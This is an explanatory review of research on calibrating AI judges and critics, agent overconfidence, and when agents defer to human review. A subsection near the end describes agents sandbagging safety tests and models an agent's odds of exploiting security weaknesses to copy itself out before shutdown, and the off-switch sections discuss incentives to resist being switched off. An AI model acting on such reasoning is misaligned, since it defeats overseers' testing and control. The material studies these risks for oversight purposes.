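Faulty changes can pass both checkers more often if the second sees the first one's approval, even when their errors would otherwise be independent. If seeing the approval turns a quarter of the second checker's correct rejections into approvals, the share of faulty changes that pass both rises from 9% to about 14%. Showing the second checker only the work avoids this.

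The debate experiments give some idea of how easily agents sway one another, though a checker told to find faults might be harder to sway. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic debates, Qwen copies adopted the most common answer almost as often when they saw only two others (69% of the time) as when they saw all nine (73%).

### Counting shared evidence once

Pooled confidence can sometimes be corrected without changing the models. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had pairs of models answer a question, exchange their reasoning once and answer again. Each model kept its first answer unless the exchange raised its confidence by more than a fitted threshold. The method then combined the two models' confidences using their log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), where c is a model's confidence.

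When the two models agree, the method adds their log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds in the arithmetic above. Two models that agree with 80% confidence each therefore get a joint confidence of 94%. When they disagree, the method picks the more confident model's answer and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger.

The combined estimate was overconfident, even though the researchers had already calibrated each model's confidence on cases with known answers. This happened because the formula treats two overlapping opinions as independent evidence. To correct for it, they multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount w, which they chose using a separate set of such cases.

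If w is 1, the models count as independent. If w is 0.5, two equally confident models that agree count as one. The fitted w had a median of 0.65 and was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. At the median, two models that agree with 80% confidence get a joint confidence of 86%, compared with 94% if they were independent.

The discount cut the expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when models stated their confidence. It doesn't change the chosen answers and hardly changes how they rank by confidence, so it doesn't help an overseer decide which answers to recheck.

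Combining the models did help separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The researchers removed each system's least confident answers step by step and measured the accuracy of the rest. By this measure, their method beat a system that debated only when its members disagreed, by a median of a little over two points. They tested only two models and one exchange at a time, and a larger group would need its own discount on confidence.

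Debate had mixed effects on accuracy. Compared with the better single model, plain debate lowered the score by 3 to 8 points on tests of reading comprehension, stance detection and hate-speech detection, and raised it by 4 points on university subjects. Debating only when the first answers differed removed most of the losses, and raised the score by about 5 points on hate speech and 3 on university subjects. But the single model didn't revise its answer, so some of the gains may come from revision rather than debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna's controls show how much revision alone can achieve.

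### Weighting by track record

An overseer could also ignore what the models say about their confidence and look at how often they have been right. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, give each debater a memory of past debates with known outcomes. Before each new round, a debater retrieves similar past debates and estimates how reliable each of the others is:

reliability = Σ (similarity × 1 if that debater was right, 0 if wrong) / Σ similarity

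The method measures similarity between the other debater's current response and its response in the past debate. If a debater's current response has a similarity of 0.9 to a past response that was wrong and 0.6 to one that was right, its reliability is 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.4. The method labels responses with reliability above 0.55 as high confidence and those below 0.45 as low confidence. It shows the other debaters these labels and the retrieved debates.

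The table compares this with other methods. Each figure is the average accuracy over four tests of mathematics, economics, engineering and common misconceptions, with three debaters running on the same model.

| Model | One answer (%) | Separate answers and a vote (%) | Plain debate (%) | Debate with track records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
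| Gemma-3-4B | 44.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 50.5 |

Voting on separate answers beat plain debate for Qwen2.5-7B, but debate was clearly better for the newer Qwen3-8B, mostly because of the mathematics and engineering tests. Bertalanič and Fortuna's results therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that discussion never helps small models. The vote used only first answers, though, so letting each model revise its answer alone might have closed some of the gap.

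Using track records improved on the best alternative by one to two points. Removing the reliability labels lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points, which suggests the labels account for much of the improvement. Removing the retrieved debates made no real difference for Qwen3-8B.

The method helped most when the majority started out wrong. In those cases, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 29% of the economics questions, compared with 18% in plain debate, and on 27% of the engineering questions, compared with 17%. The group still failed about seven times out of ten in both subjects. On engineering questions, the labels made debaters with a right answer less likely to switch to a wrong one, reducing the rate from 41% to 26%. The labels had no such effect on economics questions.

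The three debaters are copies of one model, so none of them has much of a separate track record. The reliability score probably works by recognising the kinds of answer that this model tends to get wrong. It also requires someone to know which answers in past debates were right. Jin and colleagues used the tests' answer keys, and they warn that a memory full of mistaken outcomes could reinforce a wrong consensus. It would therefore be risky to rely on an overconfident judge to decide the outcomes.

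Track records should be more useful in teams whose members differ in ability. In the earlier example, three independent models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and their majority is right 79% of the time. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of that model's past accuracy gives the strong model a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each. The strong model then always outvotes the other two, so the team is right 90% of the time.

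In that example, the weaker models never change the result. They can contribute more if they have information that the strong one lacks. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels learned more from them on tasks where the two models were less alike. An overseer choosing a second judge should therefore consider both how often it is right and which faults it catches that the first judge misses.

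## How does overconfidence affect what an autonomous agent attempts and when it asks for help?

A critic judges finished work, but an autonomous agent often has to choose whether to attempt a task, leave it alone or ask for help, so its confidence also affects which work gets started. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied these choices in three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. Models predicted whether they could solve programming tasks, chose which paid work to accept, and estimated their chances of success partway through longer tasks.

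### Predicting success before starting

In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that attempting a task and failing would be a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the tasks in a separate step.

Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave somewhat higher estimates to tasks they could solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before making its prediction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model would predict its success if it could reason first.

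In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked for similar predictions on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models on these tasks, with two small models of about nine billion parameters each, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training for this kind of work. The table shows results on two benchmarks, with mean predictions calculated from the other two figures.

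| Benchmark and model | Success rate (%) | Mean prediction (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite, GLM-5.2 | 73 | 86 | 13 |
| TBLite, Tmax-9B | 55 | 77 | 22 |
| TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 80 | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 | 62 | 77 | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B | 32 | 56 | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B | 22 | 63 | 41 |

On TBLite, the success rates of Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B differ by 31 points, but their mean predictions differ by only nine. Tmax-9B is less overconfident mainly because it solves more tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 was harder, and the models lowered their predictions by nearly as much as their success rates fell.

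GLM-5.2's predictions still weren't very informative. Their Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, where lower is better, and predicting its overall success rate for every task would have scored about 0.20. The best systems on Terminal-Bench 2.1 solve 87% of the tasks, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

Developers like small models because they can run on a laptop or phone. An agent built on a small model could pass difficult tasks to a larger one, but only if the small model can recognise which tasks are too hard for it. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so an agent that relied on Qwen's estimate would have kept the task and failed.

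The small model could instead try several times and submit the attempt it judges best. Qwen3.5-9B solved 85% of the TBLite tasks at least once in 32 attempts. But when it chose which attempt to submit, it succeeded on only 54% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 reached 65% when choosing from the same attempts.

### Choosing which contracts to accept

In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, each model received nine programming contracts, one at a time. Each contract paid $1 for a correct solution and charged $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it was correct. Earlier contracts stayed in its prompt, and Barkan and colleagues told it in the instructions that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

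Half of the contracts were for tasks that every tested model had solved, and half were for tasks that none had. A model would therefore make no profit on average if it accepted every contract or declined every contract. A model that could always tell the two kinds of task apart would accept half of the contracts and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. Leaving out tasks that only some models could solve probably made the choice easier than it would be in ordinary work.

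Despite its failures, GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate or its stated chance of success over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed at about $0 per contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and its profit rose. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered. At that acceptance rate, a model that chose at random would still earn nothing on average, but one that succeeded on 65% of the contracts it accepted would earn $0.15 per contract offered.

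Claude Sonnet 3.5's profit rose because it started declining the contracts it was less sure of. It could already detect a difference between solvable and unsolvable tasks, and it didn't get better at telling them apart.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by declining more contracts. But every model remained overconfident, with a mean estimate above 50% even after it had failed repeatedly. The models never found out whether they could have completed the contracts they declined, so an agent that became too cautious would get no evidence that it was turning down work it could do.

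### Did the models act on their own estimates?

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given their inflated confidence estimates. They grouped the decisions by how much profit the model had made so far and, for each group, found the cutoff in stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

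A cutoff also shows how a model weighs losses against gains. If *u(w)* is the value that the model places on a total profit of *w*, and it is indifferent between accepting and declining when its chance of success is *p*, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

A model with no profit so far and a cutoff of 0.7 would treat losing a dollar as about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as gaining one is good. All the models were risk averse in this sense, so their cutoffs were fairly high, and a small drop in confidence could move many estimates below them.

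*Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, an earlier workshop version of the research, attributes the higher profits to increased risk aversion, while the later paper gives more weight to the fall in overconfidence. Either change would lead a model to decline more contracts.

The evidence that models act on their estimates is weaker for models that accepted almost everything. A cutoff below all of a model's estimates would predict those decisions correctly even if its confidence did not affect them. The models also wrote each estimate immediately before the decision, which may have made the two more consistent.

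*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes the researchers' earlier simulation, in which a fixed rule accepted a contract whenever the model's stated chance of success was above a cutoff. With the cutoff at 0.5, which would be right for calibrated estimates, GPT-4.1 accepted every contract and earned nothing. With the cutoff at 0.97, it earned about $0.10 per contract. When the cutoff was not adjusted for overconfidence, the least capable model, Llama 3 70B, earned the most because it was less overconfident than the others.

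If a share *f* of the contracts is solvable, and the agent accepts a share *a* of the solvable ones and *b* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit is

f × a − (1 − f) × b

When half of the contracts are solvable, any agent that accepts solvable ones more often than unsolvable ones makes a profit. When only one in ten is solvable, an agent has to accept solvable ones more than nine times as often as unsolvable ones to make a profit. None of the simulated models beat random choice when solvable contracts were very rare. None beat it when nearly all contracts were solvable either, because accepting every contract is then hard to improve on.

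### When mistakes become more expensive

The contracts always had the same penalty for failure, but in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty to see whether models would become more careful. Ten models answered questions under a scoring rule like the one Kalai and colleagues propose, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, with λ as high as 100. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 1, about 0.91 when λ is 10, and about 0.99 when λ is 100.

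The models kept answering nearly every question however large the penalty was. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. But a model that is 70% sure should answer when the penalty λ is 1 and abstain when it is 10, and the models mostly didn't switch to abstaining.

The table shows how four of the models scored on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, with penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided each score by 1 + λ to average across penalties. In the last column, they applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide.

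| Model | Mean stated confidence | Choices consistent with that confidence | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the threshold improved the scores of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they weren't using. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Their confidence was so inflated that many wrong answers passed even a high threshold. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its average confidence was much lower.

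The consistency figures measure only whether a model's actions matched its stated confidence. Qwen3-Next did better than GPT-5-nano largely because its stated confidence was close to certainty, which made answering look justified.

The prompt may also have discouraged abstention by asking the models for their best answer. In a second version, the researchers told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, which made almost no difference. But that version still asked for the best answer, and neither version included the threshold.

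### Would better confidence lead to better choices?

Barkan and colleagues' results suggest that it would, while Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it might not. Both can be true because an agent can act on its confidence without considering the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent accepts any task that it thinks has at least a 70% chance of success. Its decisions would look sensible, if a little cautious, when success earns $1 and failure costs $1. If failure cost $100, the same rule would lead to large losses. Researchers could test this by running the contract experiment with different penalties.

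Other differences between the experiments could have affected the results. The contractors decided whether to accept work before doing any of it, whereas the quiz-takers may already have worked out an answer before deciding whether to abstain. The contractors also saw their losses add up, while the quiz-takers never learned whether they were right. The prompt in the contract experiment emphasized declining doubtful work much more than the quiz prompt did.

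Both experiments use models' stated confidence, which may differ from any internal estimate that guides their choices. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* instead infers confidence from how models behave in a game. It finds that they tend to act overconfidently on reasoning questions, especially when they have to write a short answer rather than pick from a list. This suggests that overconfidence affects how models act as well as the confidence they state.

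If an agent behaves like Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the contract experiment, lowering its inflated confidence should alone prevent some bad attempts. For an agent that answers regardless of the penalty, developers would also need a separate program to compare its confidence with a threshold based on the stakes. That program would still need accurate confidence estimates, because applying the right threshold to inflated estimates left every model worse off than if it had never answered.

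### Confidence during a long task

An agent that starts a task it can't finish may still realise this before it does any damage. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per problem, such as running a command or editing a file. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by contrast, estimates for Claude Opus 4.5's work fell sharply partway through. Those estimates came from separate agents reading a record of the unfinished work. An agent may therefore be more optimistic about a task when it does the work itself, though the models and tasks also differed.

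The Sonnet models' confidence estimates were most useful early in a task. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which helped to distinguish those tasks from the ones they would fail. It then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and the estimates became worse at distinguishing the two groups than at the start. An overseer that waited for one of these agents to report trouble would probably have waited too long. For most of the OpenAI models, the estimates distinguished the two groups better as the work went on. The reasoning models did no better than the others, although the researchers had expected them to.

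Lin and colleagues measured agents' stated confidence over up to 50 steps and found that it didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also found that averaging over the whole run could hide overconfidence that appears late, when an agent is about to submit its work.

An agent can state accurate confidence in each step and still be overconfident about the whole task. Suppose it takes ten steps and is right 95% of the time on each, as it claims. It will get all ten right about 60% of the time if the errors are independent, but 95% of the time if they all occur in the same 5% of runs. To estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds, an overseer would therefore need to know how the errors are related, as well as the agent's confidence in each step.

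Lin and colleagues argue that the most useful quantity is how much stepping in now would improve the outcome, because a task can be likely to fail whether or not anyone helps. For example, an agent that can't complete a booking because every hotel in town is full gains nothing by passing the job to a person.

### When is it worth asking?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a simple mathematical model of when a machine benefits from letting a person overrule it. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It wants what is best for the person but may be unsure whether the action would help or harm them. Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth zero. If the person always makes the right decision, the average gain from deferring instead of taking the best option alone is

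E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The gain is never negative, because the person approves helpful actions and blocks harmful ones. But if the robot is certain about U, the gain is zero, because the person would only make the choice that the robot would have made anyway. The same is true if the robot is unsure how helpful the action is but certain that it isn't harmful.

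In practice, asking also takes up a person's time. Suppose an agent wants to make a change that gains 1 point if it is good and loses 9 if it is bad, and asking a completely reliable reviewer subtracts 0.5 points. If the change has a probability *p* of being good, asking is worth *p* − 0.5 points on average, because the reviewer approves good changes and blocks bad ones.

| Chance that the change is good | Act alone | Ask the reviewer | Do nothing |
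|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.90 | +0.49 | 0 |
| 0.92 | +0.20 | +0.42 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −3.00 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −5.00 | −0.10 | 0 |

An agent that is 99% confident it will succeed acts alone and expects to gain 0.90. If its real chance of success is 60%, it loses 3.00 on average, whereas asking for help would have gained 0.10.

In general, if a good change gains B, a bad one loses L and asking loses k, asking a reliable reviewer is better than acting alone when *p* is below 1 − k/L, and better than doing nothing when *p* is above k/B. In this example, the agent should ask whenever *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.944. If it overstated a 60% chance as 90%, it would still ask, so the overconfidence would do no harm.

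The more a mistake could lose, the surer the agent should be before acting alone. If a bad change lost 99 points instead of 9, the agent should ask unless it was at least 99.5% sure. Models that ignore the size of a penalty, as those in Wang and colleagues' tests mostly did, would not ask more often. A model that tried to follow this rule would still have trouble if it gave its confidence only in multiples of 5%, as models often do, because it couldn't state any value between 95% and 100%.

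### Reviewers make mistakes too

The case for asking is weaker when the reviewer is unreliable. Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. With the same gain, loss and cost, asking is now worth

0.9p − 0.1 × 9 × (1 − p) − 0.5

For a change with a 60% chance of being good, this is −0.32, so the agent should drop the change. Asking is still much better than acting alone, but it is the best option only when *p* is between about 0.78 and 0.93, a much narrower range than with a perfect reviewer.

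*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is very certain what the person wants and knows that the person doesn't always choose rationally. Overconfidence makes this problem worse, because it also affects how much weight an agent gives to a refusal. If an agent is 99% sure that a change is good and this reviewer rejects it, Bayes' rule gives

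(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

The agent would still be 92% sure, which is above the 90% it needs to act, so it would conclude that the reviewer was probably wrong and that it should go ahead. If it had started from the true 60%, the rejection would have lowered its confidence to 14%.

Developers can require human approval for certain actions and enforce that rule outside the agent, rather than relying on the agent to judge when to ask. For example, a payment system could refuse any transfer above $1,000 until a person approves it, however confident the agent is. But this works only for actions that developers can identify in advance as risky.

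An agent can also ask too often. Suppose a change has a 98% chance of being good, but the agent estimates 90%. With the perfect reviewer, asking is worth 0.48 and acting alone 0.80, so each unnecessary question loses 0.32 points. That is about a tenth of the 3.1 points the overconfident agent lost in the earlier example, but the losses add up if the agent asks about everything. A reviewer with hundreds of requests a day may also read each one less carefully.

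### Being unsure about the right thing

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from the person's imperfect choices. It proves that, in this setting, the robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty alone isn't enough, because the robot may be unsure about the wrong thing.

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old customer records, and the agent can't tell whether "old" means over five years or over ten. It is certain that the company wants records over ten years old deleted in either case, so it sees no reason to ask before deleting those. But the company is in a legal dispute and has to keep all its records. The agent is uncertain about the cutoff but wrongly assumes that deletion is allowed.

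The agent has the wrong prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. If it gives the legal dispute zero probability, no evidence can change its mind. If it gives the dispute a tiny probability, it may still delete the records before it sees enough evidence. The signalling-game paper leaves open whether designers could use what they know about people's preferences to choose priors that favour deferring. A prior that was too cautious would again lead the agent to ask unnecessary questions.

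The experiments on programming tasks measure whether a model accurately predicts that it can complete a clearly specified task, so they don't test this kind of mistake. An agent could be perfectly calibrated about whether its deletion script will run and still be wrong about whether the company wants it to run.

### An agent that works against its overseer

The off-switch game assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person. If an agent has other aims, knowing its own abilities better could make it more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues considered an agent that sandbags, meaning it deliberately scores below its ability on a safety test. Suppose it wants to score 50% and expects to get 90% of the questions right if it tries, but would really get 60%. If it tries on five-ninths of the questions and deliberately fails the rest, it scores only 33%.

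In the simulations, every model fell far short of its target. Claude Opus 4's target was to match GPT-4.1 on the programming tasks, but it scored well below the much weaker GPT-4o mini. A score that low could alert the developers that something was wrong.

They also considered an agent looking for a weakness in its security controls so that it can copy itself to an outside computer. Suppose it can exploit a share *f* of the weaknesses it finds. It attempts a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the ones it can't exploit, and a failed attempt has a probability *c* of getting it shut down. Its chance of escaping before that happens is

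(f × a) / (f × a + (1 − f) × b × c)

The researchers chose the other values so that an agent attempting weaknesses at random would escape 5% of the time. For many models, the estimated chance was about 10%, so these models would attempt weaknesses they could exploit about twice as often as ones they couldn't. The estimates are based on the models' predictions on ordinary programming tasks, not on actual escape attempts. They also assume that the agent chooses the best possible confidence cutoff, which an overconfident agent might not do.

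## Can a critic's confidence be corrected after training?

Developers can correct a critic's confidence after training without changing the model, using cases whose right answers they know. This suits commercial models, which most developers can't retrain. Rewards for calibrated confidence, by contrast, change the model during training, and prompting it to look for bugs or consider that it might lose changes what it writes.

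The simplest corrections work on the log-odds of the critic's stated confidence, c. Temperature scaling divides them by a number T:

new confidence = σ(log(c/(1 − c)) / T)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns log-odds back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a and adds another, b:

new confidence = σ(a × log(c/(1 − c)) + b)

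Developers choose T, or a and b, to minimize the average logarithmic penalty on the labelled cases, as in pretraining.

For example, suppose a critic gives one group of patches a 0.95 chance of working and another group 0.8. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers these to 0.81 and 0.67. If the first group works 60% of the time and the second 30%, no temperature can correct the second group's confidence, because dividing the log-odds by T never moves a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b, can correct both groups with a = 0.80 and b = −1.96.

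### Why rescaling can't separate good work from bad

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the confidences, and so does Platt scaling when its slope a is positive. AUROC depends only on that order, so neither method changes it.

Suppose 35% of patches work, whether the critic's confidence in them was 0.95 or 0.8. The calibrated confidence is then the base rate, 0.35, for every patch, and Platt scaling produces it with slope a = 0 and intercept b = −0.62. An overseer that requires 0.9 would then accept none of the patches, but it couldn't tell from the confidence which ones work.

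A negative *a* would reverse the order of the confidence scores, which could help with judges that are more confident when they are wrong, like the Qwen3.5 models that Qi and colleagues tested. It would turn an AUROC of 0.32 into 0.68, but it would make the ranking worse on any task where the judge is more confident when it is right.

Fitting a separate correction for each kind of work can also help. If a critic states 0.9 confidence on everything but is right on 95% of short scripts and 60% of database changes, separate corrections would show that the database changes need human review. The critic still couldn't tell which database changes were bad.

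### Using a correction on another task

Developers often have labelled cases for one kind of work and want to use a correction fitted on those cases for another kind. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests whether this works with 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, summarization and programming. The judges rated the correctness of small models' answers from 0 to 1, with a reference answer for comparison. For each judge, the researchers fitted corrections on 24 answers from one task and tested them on 24 answers from another. They did this for every ordered pair of tasks and repeated it for eight judges with a second model's answers, for 1,176 transfers in all.

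A correction did "harm" if it gave a worse Brier score on the new task than the judge's original numbers did. The table covers the 448 main transfers, which used eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters as judges.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
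| Temperature scaling, fitted on all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

The paper mainly compares 34% with 9%, but those figures come from corrections that differ in both method and labels. Using labels from the new task reduces the harm caused by Platt scaling from 34% to 12%. It reduces the harm caused by temperature scaling only from 13% to 9%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few judges and tasks.

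Platt scaling is riskier than temperature scaling because its intercept, b, can carry over the old task's success rate. About a fifth of the fitted curves were almost flat, so they gave every answer nearly the same confidence. If that confidence is 0.9 and only 10% of answers on the new task are right, the Brier score is 0.73. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so a strong correction moves every confidence towards 0.5, where the Brier score is 0.25 whatever the success rate.

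Much of the improvement probably came from this flattening. The original ratings had an average Brier score of 0.414, and the best correction reduced it to about 0.243, only just below 0.25.

Platt scaling fitted on another task did more harm to better judges. It did harm in 55% of transfers for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels improved the score to 0.180 and never did harm.

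A better Brier score didn't guarantee better decisions either. When answers rated 0.5 or higher were accepted, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss from decisions by more than 40%. Developers who recalibrate a judge therefore also need to recheck their acceptance threshold.

### Why the new task needs labels

The paper proves that no method can guarantee calibration on new work by adjusting a judge from its scores alone, without labels showing which answers were right. Suppose the new answers all look alike and get the same score. Either 25% or 75% of them might be right, and without labels there is no way to tell which. Any method has to give the same confidence in both cases, so it must be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

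Extra assumptions can sometimes replace labels. If only the mix of cases has changed, and each kind of case is as likely to be right as before, developers can give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. This reweighting improved the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.26 in a simulation designed to need it. On the real tasks, it did not change the average score, because questions in different tasks shared too few words for any old cases to count as similar.

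A large difference between the two tasks in the share of right answers is also not a reliable warning sign for developers. Its correlation with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was only 0.25, and 0.09 with the second model's answers, and neither was clearly different from zero. For example, half of the answers could be right on both tasks even if those rated 0.75 were right 75% of the time on the old task and 25% on the new one. The judge's Brier score on 16 labelled answers from the new task better predicted how well a correction would work.

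The researchers also devised a formal test to detect when a correction fails on a new task. In simulations with 1,024 labels per task, it detected only 13% of the failures, so a few labels are more useful for refitting the correction than for testing it.

The exact percentages in this audit are uncertain. Each task had only 40 questions, and the judges answered without reasoning first. The prompt asked how correct an answer was, so a rating of 0.5 could have meant "half right" rather than a 50% chance of being right. For summaries and one set of factual questions, the labels came from word overlap with a reference. A small model decided the borderline cases, including 65% of the summaries. But temperature scaling on new labels remained the best or joint best method when the researchers changed the prompts or split the questions differently.

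### Reading the judge's internal activations

Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Activations might contain information about a verdict's reliability that the stated confidence leaves out, so using them could improve discrimination as well as calibration.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the probability that a judge's verdict is right. The estimate is a weighted sum of the activations in one of the judge's middle layers, at the last token. The researchers chose the weights to minimize the Brier score on 4,000 comparisons with known answers. With a probe, the judge has to run only once per case, instead of the ten times they used for repeated votes.

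They tested the probes on JudgeBench and on RewardBench, an easier set of comparisons. Neither benchmark was in the training data. The table gives the expected calibration error, in points, for three judges. J1 Llama 8B is a small model with extra training as a judge.

| Judge | JudgeBench: stated | Ten votes | Probe | RewardBench: stated | Ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
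| Qwen 32B | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 26.3 | 25.9 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 19.0 |

The probes had roughly half the error of stated confidence on JudgeBench but more error on RewardBench, where they were too cautious. J1 Llama 8B was right on 84% of RewardBench pairs, so its probe's error of 19 points implies an average confidence of about 65% if the probe was consistently too low. That is close to the judge's accuracy of about 60% on the kinds of comparisons used for training. The probe seems to have carried over the success rate from those harder comparisons, much as Platt scaling can.

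Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is an advantage where wrongly accepting work is harmful. Caution reduces false acceptance, but it also sends more good work to people.

The probes hardly improved discrimination. On JudgeBench, using the probes instead of stated confidence raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71 for Qwen 32B, left it at 0.58 for Llama 70B, and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.62 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The probes also had an advantage in the calibration comparison, because they learned from 4,000 labelled cases and the other methods had none. Applying Platt scaling to the stated confidence, using the same cases, might have worked nearly as well without access to the activations.

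### Having another model weigh the reasons

Tian and colleagues use a model they call a fuser to combine their judges' verdicts and explanations. It also receives the question, both answers and the judges' confidence, then gives its own verdict and confidence. They prompt it to focus on the quality of the explanations rather than the stated confidence. This could improve discrimination, because one judge's explanation may expose a mistake that the others missed.

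The best fuser, Qwen3-235B, was right on 86.3% of JudgeBench pairs, with an expected calibration error of 6.4 points. When it judged alone, it was right on 77.4%, with a calibration error of 11.8 points. Some of that gain comes from having several judges. A majority vote of the judges was right on 80.0% of pairs, with a calibration error of 10.8 points. A vote weighted towards more certain judges was right on 81.7%, with a calibration error of 8.5 points.

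Qwen3-235B corrected 34 of the majority vote's wrong verdicts and changed 12 right ones to wrong. GPT-4o corrected 6 and changed 112 to wrong, which left it no more accurate than when it judged alone. Only two of the 12 fusers had a lower calibration error than the best vote.

A model's accuracy as a judge is a poor guide to how well it combines other judges' work. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as accurate as Qwen3-235B when judging alone, but its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 68.6% when it acted as the fuser. Developers would therefore need labelled cases to choose a fuser, even though the method doesn't use any. Tian and colleagues identified the best fuser on the same 350 pairs they used to measure its performance, so its advantage is probably somewhat overstated.

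This method requires one run of every judge and a longer run of the fuser. If all the judges make the same mistake, their explanations may not reveal it to the fuser.

### Accepting only above a tested threshold

Developers can also set an overseer's threshold from observed error rates instead of correcting the judge's confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a way to choose that threshold with a guarantee. They measure whether the judge agrees with people about which of two answers is better. If α is the tolerable rate of disagreement, the method ensures that

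P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ limits the chance that an unlucky sample of labelled cases leads to a threshold that is too low.

The method starts at a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts the disagreements among the labelled cases above the threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds α.

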